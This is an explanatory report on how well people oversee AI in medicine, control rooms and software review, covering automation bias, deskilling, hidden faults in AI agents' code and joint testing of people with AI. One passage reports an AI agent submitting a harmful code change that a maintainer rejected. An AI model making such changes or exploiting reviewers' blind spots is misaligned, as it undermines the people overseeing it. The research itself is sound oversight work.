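In each block, participants met only one of the two criteria, which were to beat the AI and to do at least as well as people working unaided. In the first block they scored 81%, below the AI's 90%, so the AI would have done better alone. In the later blocks they beat the AI but did worse than people working unaided. Beating the AI means little once it is failing, since in the last block a single correct answer was enough. If people are meant to be a safeguard against malfunctions, the more useful test is whether they do at least as well with the AI as without it.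 A hospital should decide which test it means before it writes "human oversight" into a procedure.

Neither criterion covers whether anyone reports the fault. A doctor could repeatedly and correctly override a faulty AI, meet both criteria and never report the fault, while a colleague follows the AI's advice. Since so few participants noticed the decline, an organisation would need to measure reporting separately.

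### Automation bias and reasonable reliance

A doctor's reliance on an AI becomes automation bias when she stops looking at evidence she could easily check, or keeps deferring after the evidence has changed. Following advice that turns out to be wrong isn't enough. In the table, a doctor who defers to a 96% accurate AI whenever they disagree will be right in 86% of those cases. That is a sensible policy even though she will be wrong in the other 14%, but it is a bad one when the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%.

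Researchers often can't tell whether the AI caused a person's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake alone. Collecting an unaided answer first, as Schlicker and colleagues did for half of their participants, avoids the problem.

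Asking people why they changed their minds also helps. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reread mammograms with an AI's output. (BI-RADS is the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks.) When they changed a grade, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first impression. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. An adviser should prompt people to look at the image again. Becoming more confident because the AI agrees adds little if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

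Overseers can also trust AI too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject information because it came from a machine. This aversion may be why doctors in the clinical studies described earlier kept wrong diagnoses when a more accurate AI disagreed. Training people simply to distrust AI would risk replacing automation bias with algorithmic aversion.

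### Wrong grades, false alarms and missed cancers

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, assesses the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

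| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, readers of all experience levels scored almost the same. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the beginners but still got most of the mammograms wrong. Comparing these scores overstates the harm of bad advice relative to no advice, because good advice presumably raised the higher scores. Thirty percent of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than with real products, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but that the experiment can't show how large the effect is in ordinary screening.

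Experience offered more protection in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features. On the scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone but only 23% when the AI had marked something. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage rests on 30 ratings, so the study can't show that experts are immune. One possible reason experience helped more here is that a mark on an artery gives the reader a specific spot to inspect, while a suggested BI-RADS grade sums up the whole image. Sánchez makes a similar argument about AI advice generally and labels it a hypothesis.

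An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The study had few readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the finding matters because most safeguards assume that there is an output to check.

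Warning people that an AI is unreliable doesn't reliably stop them from following its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. General training may not be enough either. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given a language model's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given advice without the errors. The course didn't fully protect them, but it may still have helped, which the trial couldn't test without a group of untrained doctors.

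Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar damage whether doctors thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. So some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary difficulty of rejecting advice from a reputable source.

### Do people lose the skill?

Bainbridge predicted that overseers would lose the skills they need to take over. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites *Flying the Needles*, a study of airline pilots that found that flight-deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. In medicine, the main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure.

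*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the equipment switched AI on or off automatically according to the date, so the same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, regularly worked without it. The comparison leaves out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

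The study has no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who advised caution for this reason. One possible explanation is that doctors were much busier and looked less carefully. The analysis includes 795 colonoscopies from the months before AI and 1,382 from the months after, with and without AI, even though it leaves out the first 100 at each centre. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change, and these matter most for preventing cancer.

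A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI in colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

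| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results without AI differed reliably from before. For experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a change from a 24% drop to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate, a 31% drop, is outside that range, although the two studies counted different things. The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain because some did very few procedures in the last phase, one only 14.

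Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies conflict because they asked different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the machine to mark something could hurt doctors' unaided work while they still use AI regularly, then fade once they stop. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors barely relied on AI, so they had no reason to get worse without it. In the table, AI made no difference to them even while it was on.

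Even if the effect is temporary, it matters when a system fails. If a hospital's AI goes down, its doctors will have used it as recently as the day before, like the Polish doctors. A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. However, doctors may improve over three years even without AI, which could hide some loss of skill.

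### When people did catch the mistakes

In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, a software project's human maintainer (the person who decides which changes it accepts) rejected an AI agent's harmful change. Measuring how often people do this, and under what conditions, takes repeated trials with known faults.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran such trials with 36 programmers. Each used an AI coding agent for six short Python tasks, and the code had to pass an automatic check before they could submit it. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it failed the check, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it passed but broke a less obvious requirement, which programmers could discover only by reading the code closely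 or testing it with unusual inputs.

Programmers readily dealt with the visible failures, partly because they couldn't hand in the task until the check passed. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Several things distinguished the successes:

- **Skill at the task.** Beginners resolved 17% of hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowing the work matters more than knowing the tool. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, though, and experience made no difference among Schlicker and colleagues' doctors.
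- **Time.** Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the fault, so the figures exaggerate how much longer they spent looking for it. They also spent more of it without typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking.
- **Feedback.** After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The success rate rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for some of this, because nobody did the second round without seeing the results.
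- **A recent failure.** When a hidden fault came straight after a visible one, programmers resolved 12 of 24. With one correct task in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are tiny and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, but Bainbridge would have expected a success to lower people's guard.

Visible cues worked for the programmers but not for the doctors listening to heart sounds, even though the pictures in the doctors' last block didn't match the sounds. The difference may be that the failed check showed programmers directly that the code was wrong and stopped them from going on, while the doctors had to work out for themselves what a mismatched picture meant. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She also warned that automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. An AI that gives a fluent answer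 to a case it can't handle hides its failure in a similar way. Engineers can make some failures obvious, for example with software that rejects a heart recording before a doctor sees it if the sound and picture don't match.

None of these experiments varied what people stood to gain from careful checking, so the case for better incentives rests on argument. Mitchell and colleagues recommend replacing targets that reward the quantity of output with rewards for good oversight. They also suggest training reviewers in the kinds of errors to expect from a particular system, which is more specific than a general course on AI. A hospital could check whether this training works by testing doctors and the AI together on cases where the AI does badly, as in Joint Activity Testing.

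Bainbridge, like Mitchell and colleagues, wants overseers to keep doing the work themselves. She proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators almost never have to step in.

A hospital can estimate the harm to patients when doctors practise colonoscopy without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight patients that they would have found with AI, or fewer if AI helps less in everyday practice, as the Norwegian results suggest. The clinic would keep its doctors in practice and learn how well they work on their own before the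 system fails, but it would have to decide whether it could justify the missed adenomas to those patients.

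## What have deployments in critical processes shown?

Many of the experiments used planted errors or specially selected cases. In live work, faults are rarer and people know that the result counts, so the same tool may do better or worse. A few organisations have let researchers measure what happened after they introduced AI into a real process. These studies compared people working with and without AI. None let the AI work alone, so they can show augmentation but not synergy.

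### Breast screening in Sweden

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram separately. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms for which a second reading was most useful. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. This is a cautious form of deferral, since the AI decides how many radiologists read a mammogram but never clears a woman by itself.

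Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection and workload figures below come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

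| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers chose it because these include the cancers that radiologists missed. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not much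 worse on this measure, but not that AI prevented interval cancers.

The gain in sensitivity needs similar care in interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the control group (1.76 per 1,000), its sensitivity would still have been 78%, because the radiologists found more cancers at screening. Some of those extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. The position paper argues against overdiagnosis because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reassuring, but only further screening rounds can show how many of them would otherwise have turned up later.

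The saving in work is easier to interpret. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. A 44% cut leaves 112, so about 12 women in 100 had a second reader and the other 88 depended on one radiologist. In the retrospective comparison of software versions, the version used in MASAI gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight would have gone to a single reader. A newer version gave the highest score to 93.5%, which would probably help, but the trial did not test that version.

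The trial covered one country and one screening round. AJMC (2026) adds that results could vary with less experienced radiologists and that the researchers did not record ethnicity. Because the AI group got both triage and help finding suspicious areas, the trial can't show how much each contributed. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

### Breast screening in Germany

The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Each of the 119 radiologists could choose, for each examination, whether to use software that displayed the AI's results. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. If either found something suspicious, they discussed the case with a senior colleague and decided together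 whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The AI tagged 57% of examinations as clearly normal. It also acted as a safety net. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw the alert only after forming their own view, much as in cognitive forcing. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

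After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a gain of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3.

The adjustment matters a great deal because the unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. They did this for practical reasons, such as the AI software at first being unable to enlarge all four images at once. This switching left the control group with more of the examinations likely to show cancer. The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal.

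This correction accounts only for the influences that the researchers included. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which a correct method should find no effect. Its estimate was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a smaller bias remains possible. PRAIM's result is more believable because MASAI, which assigned women at random, also found an increase in detection.

More than half of PRAIM's extra detections were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Detections of this condition rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detections of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues raise the problem of overdiagnosis and say that settling it will take two to three years of follow-up.

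The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Workload would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. No clinic did this, and the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as well if they no longer saw most of the normal ones. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

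### A language model as a safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship and often has no senior colleague to ask. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the patient's record whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal. A red signal opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician still decides what to do.

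Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The clinicians with and without the tool handled almost 40,000 visits in total. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written records, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

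In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who never saw the warnings. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool in the first month, and that difference could be due to chance.

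Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' reports are also a poor measure of good treatment. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

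The physicians who rated errors saw only the notes, which were longer when clinicians had the tool because it asked for missing details. If two clinicians treated a patient identically, the one who documented it better would seem to have made fewer errors. Some of the improvement must be real, since the tool also reduced errors such as prescribing the wrong medicine, but the study can't show how much. Pairs of physicians also agreed only moderately on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and co-wrote it.

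In 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported a follow-up trial in 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others.

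After adjustment for the clinician and the clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, whereas the raw odds were higher with it. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and another contributed 401 and 1,088. Differences between clinics could therefore have hidden a benefit in the raw figures. However, the adjusted interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

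The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If treatment errors caused every failure and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, as in the first study, failures would fall by less than three per 1,000. The trial would probably have missed an effect of that size, so its result doesn't contradict the earlier finding on errors. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

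The trial did repeat the finding on documentation. Expert physicians were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%, and the expert panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases. Unlike the first study, the trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, so its result shows what happens when a clinic only switches the tool on. A clinic that also coached its staff might do better.

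### Power grids, railways and air traffic control

Control rooms have used automation for decades. Protective devices automatically disconnect overloaded power lines, software sets routes for trains that are running to schedule, and alerts warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft are getting too close. These systems mostly follow rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning is used in live operations mainly for forecasting, such as predicting how much wind and solar power will reach a grid, and operators still decide how to respond.

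AI that recommends or takes actions is mostly at an earlier stage. The grid assistant that Mussi and colleagues described was still a proposal in 2025. Researchers have developed much of this AI on simulators. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents keep a simulated grid within its limits, and Swiss Federal Railways helped to create Flatland, a simplified railway simulator in which programs reroute trains after breakdowns. In Britain, the air traffic service NATS and the Alan Turing Institute began Project Bluebird in 2021 to develop AI controllers on a digital copy of the airspace. They planned to test the AI later alongside human controllers, without letting the AI direct aircraft.

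Researchers can simulate thousands of emergencies without endangering anyone, but a simulator includes only the problems its designers anticipated, and they may not have anticipated a late phone call from a repair crew. Competitions that score AI agents working alone also can't test whether an operator would understand an agent's advice in time or notice when it was wrong.

Trials in live control rooms would be hard even if operators were willing. Suppose each control room has one serious failure a year and an AI assistant would halve that. Researchers would need to follow about 46 control rooms with the assistant and 46 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few countries have that many control rooms of one kind, and control rooms in a connected grid affect each other. Researchers could measure something more common, such as minutes of train delay or how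 often power lines come close to their limits, but they would then have to show that this measure predicts serious failures.

### Software changes at a company that set a target

Software teams have far more data. Programmers submit proposed changes to a program as pull requests, which colleagues usually review before merging them into the main code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells customer support software, so a fault in its software would be less dangerous than one in a hospital's, but much critical software goes through the same kind of review.

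The 564 developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of that increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much. The researchers therefore compared each person's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains that were not clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, which makes it a favourable case.

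Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer, and the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

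The published shares allow a rough count of what happened to every 100 pull requests as they became 310:

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | about 145 |
| None | 11 | about 100 |

Since there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, each commented on only about a tenth more pull requests than before, on average. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. That looks like a limit on how much careful reading people were able or willing to do, and nearly all pull requests beyond that limit went through with a silent approval or no human review. But a reviewer may read code carefully and approve it silently because it needs no comment, so the count doesn't measure how much attention people paid.

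The company merged 85% of pull requests at the end of the study, down from 91%, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed about the same or fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence that quality held up. A team undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, and programmers in the experiment on hidden faults missed most of them. Teams may also repair a fault with a new change instead. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or ones that AI had introduced. Developers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, but this comparison would miss faults that appear later. The study has no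 data on outages, faults that customers encountered, or whether engineers still understand the code well enough to repair it in an emergency.

Other projects show that less human review isn't inevitable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI throughout the period. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the calculation weights contributors. The low rates were among what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once. Human review of their work fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout.

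Two studies of review practices seem to disagree. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Differences in method may explain this. The second study calculates a rate for each project first, so that a few huge projects don't dominate, and the first counts closed pull requests, which can include rejected ones. In the second study, projects that did skip review merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without it, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. An organisation short of reviewers could do the same on purpose and reserve people for the changes that could do the most damage.

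### Why the evidence differs

Breast screening has several features that make it easy to study, and each of the other settings lacks at least one.

| Setting | Roles of people and AI | Cases | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Clear: AI sorts or alerts, radiologists decide | Hundreds of thousands | Biopsies soon after, interval cancers within about two years |
| Primary care | Clear, though clinicians often set the advice aside | Over 1,000 visits a day at Penda | Often ambiguous, and serious harm is rare |
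| Control rooms | Still undecided for AI that recommends actions | Routine decisions are frequent, serious failures rare | Well recorded, but the result of a different decision is unknown |
| Software | Changed during the study as AI took over reviews | 196,212 pull requests | Undone changes recorded, faults and outages not |

Known outcomes seem to matter most for judging these deployments. The Penda trial had clear roles, thousands of patients and random assignment, but it couldn't settle whether patients benefited because few had an outcome that the researchers could count. Control rooms are hard to evaluate because serious failures are rare, and more careful record-keeping wouldn't change that. The software evidence is easier to improve. A company could link every outage to the change that caused it, and randomly choose which low-risk AI-written changes get a human reviewer.

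Institutions may also explain some of the difference. Public screening programmes already had a standard procedure to compare AI with, whereas a software company can change how it works without proving anything first. Four settings are too few to separate these explanations. Known outcomes also help to produce better AI. Vara, for example, trained its system partly on biopsy results, so screening might have shown larger benefits than the other settings even if all had been equally easy to study.

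## How is the reliability of the whole arrangement tested?

Most organisations have to decide whether an AI system and its overseers are reliable enough without a trial like the Swedish screening trial, which needed more than 100,000 women. Scoring the AI and the people separately is easier but can mislead. Suppose a hospital's AI gives a wrong result for 2% of patients, and a reviewer, tested on her own, misses 1% of errors. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.02%, or 20 undetected errors in every 100,000 cases, but this assumes she would miss the same share of errors when working with the AI.

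The multiplication is correct only if she still misses 1% of the AI's errors when she is looking at its output. The AI may go wrong on cases that are also hard for her, which would make their errors correlated. Its answer may also change where she looks and how long she spends. Neither effect shows up in separate scores for the AI and the reviewer.

### Testing people and the AI together

Joint Activity Testing tests people and an AI tool together, over cases where the tool does well and cases where it does badly. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods have developed it at Ohio State University since 2020. (Woods is the co-author, with Hollnagel, of the idea of a joint cognitive system.) They published their largest test in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance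 in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), and further details come from Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). It went roughly like this:

1. The researchers took ten historical cases from intensive care. Some of the patients had become emergencies and others had not. On some cases the AI's prediction was good, on some mediocre and on some badly misleading.
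2. They built a display of each patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, which every participant saw.
3. They prepared three AI aids to add to it. One was a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. Another marked the data that bore on the patient's condition. The third combined the two.
4. Each participant worked through the ten cases, with or without an aid, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10.
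5. The researchers compared the ratings with what had happened to the patients. High concern for an emergency and low concern for anyone else counted as good performance.
6. They reported the effect of the aids separately for good and bad predictions.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100% because the percentages compare the change in people's concern with the gap they normally leave between emergencies and other patients. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4. A loss of 100% would lower their concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 3, the rating they would normally give someone who was fine. A loss of 120% would lower it to 2.2.

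Without AI, the nurses had easily handled some of these cases, including ones on which the algorithm did poorly. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested that the nurses could make up for the algorithm's weaknesses. But when they saw the misleading prediction, they got those same cases wrong. Morey and colleagues' follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses didn't reliably recognise which predictions were right, and that neither laziness nor a decision to defer to the AI explains the result.

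The marked data made little difference when the prediction was also shown, even when the data contradicted it. Rayo said that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Shown alone, the marks had an effect similar to that of the predictions but weaker, helping when they were good and hurting when they were misleading.

The experiment has obvious limits. Most participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether qualified staff respond differently, although the analysis adjusted for clinical experience. Participants could not see the patient in person. The ten cases cover very little of what happens in intensive care, and the researchers built the tools themselves, modelling them on products in use. However, 462 people is a large sample for this kind of work, since most of the group's earlier tests had 20 to 30.

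Morey and colleagues call joint testing the only reliable way at present to predict what AI will do in real use. That claim goes further than their evidence, since supporting it would require testing a tool this way, installing it, and checking whether it performed as the test predicted. Their weaker claim, that testing the algorithm alone misses something important, is well supported.

### What an average hides

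Suppose an AI's predictions improve nurses' judgement by 60% for 95% of patients, but mislead the nurses about the other 5% and worsen their judgement by 110%. The average effect is a gain of 51.5%. If the sizes of these effects stay the same, the average remains positive until the AI misleads on more than 35% of patients, which is far too many for a hospital tool. A manager who saw only the average would therefore install the tool while it was still unsafe.

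The average also treats all changes in concern as equally important. An extra point of worry about a healthy patient takes a few minutes of somebody's time, while a point of false reassurance about a deteriorating one may lead to a death. Morey and colleagues therefore draw two minimum requirements from the experiment, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025): people and AI should be evaluated together, and across the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak.

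A Joint Activity Test deliberately includes more cases with misleading AI predictions than a ward would see, so a hospital has to measure separately how often they occur. One way is to run the AI on live cases for some months without showing anyone its output, then compare its predictions with what happened. The hospital can then combine that frequency with the joint test's measure of the harm each misleading prediction does.

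Morey and colleagues warn against simply patching whatever failures a test turns up, because a test can't include every situation and a patch can introduce new faults. They would rather organisations help professionals recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. Similarly, their preliminary design principles start from the idea that a machine should let people see when it doesn't match the world, even when it has no internal sign of the mismatch. Such a machine is hard to build, and the laboratory still considers joint testing necessary for tools that follow the principles.

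### What nuclear engineers learned about checking

Engineers have tried to measure the reliability of human checkers since long before AI. Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating how likely a person is to fail at a defined task. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates that human failure accounts for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, but adds that the label "human error" tends to hide the deeper causes.

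The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann described it in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, completed in 1983 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An analyst breaks a job into steps, draws a tree of the ways each step could go right or wrong, gives each step an error probability, and multiplies along the branches to estimate how often the whole job fails.

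Multiplying error rates can understate the chance of failure, because a person who has made one mistake is often more likely to make the next. Swain and Guttmann call this dependence. In the NRC's 1980 draft of the handbook, they consider one person who checks another's work. The chance of an undetected error would be the product of the two people's error rates if they were fully independent, a situation Swain and Guttmann call "most unusual".

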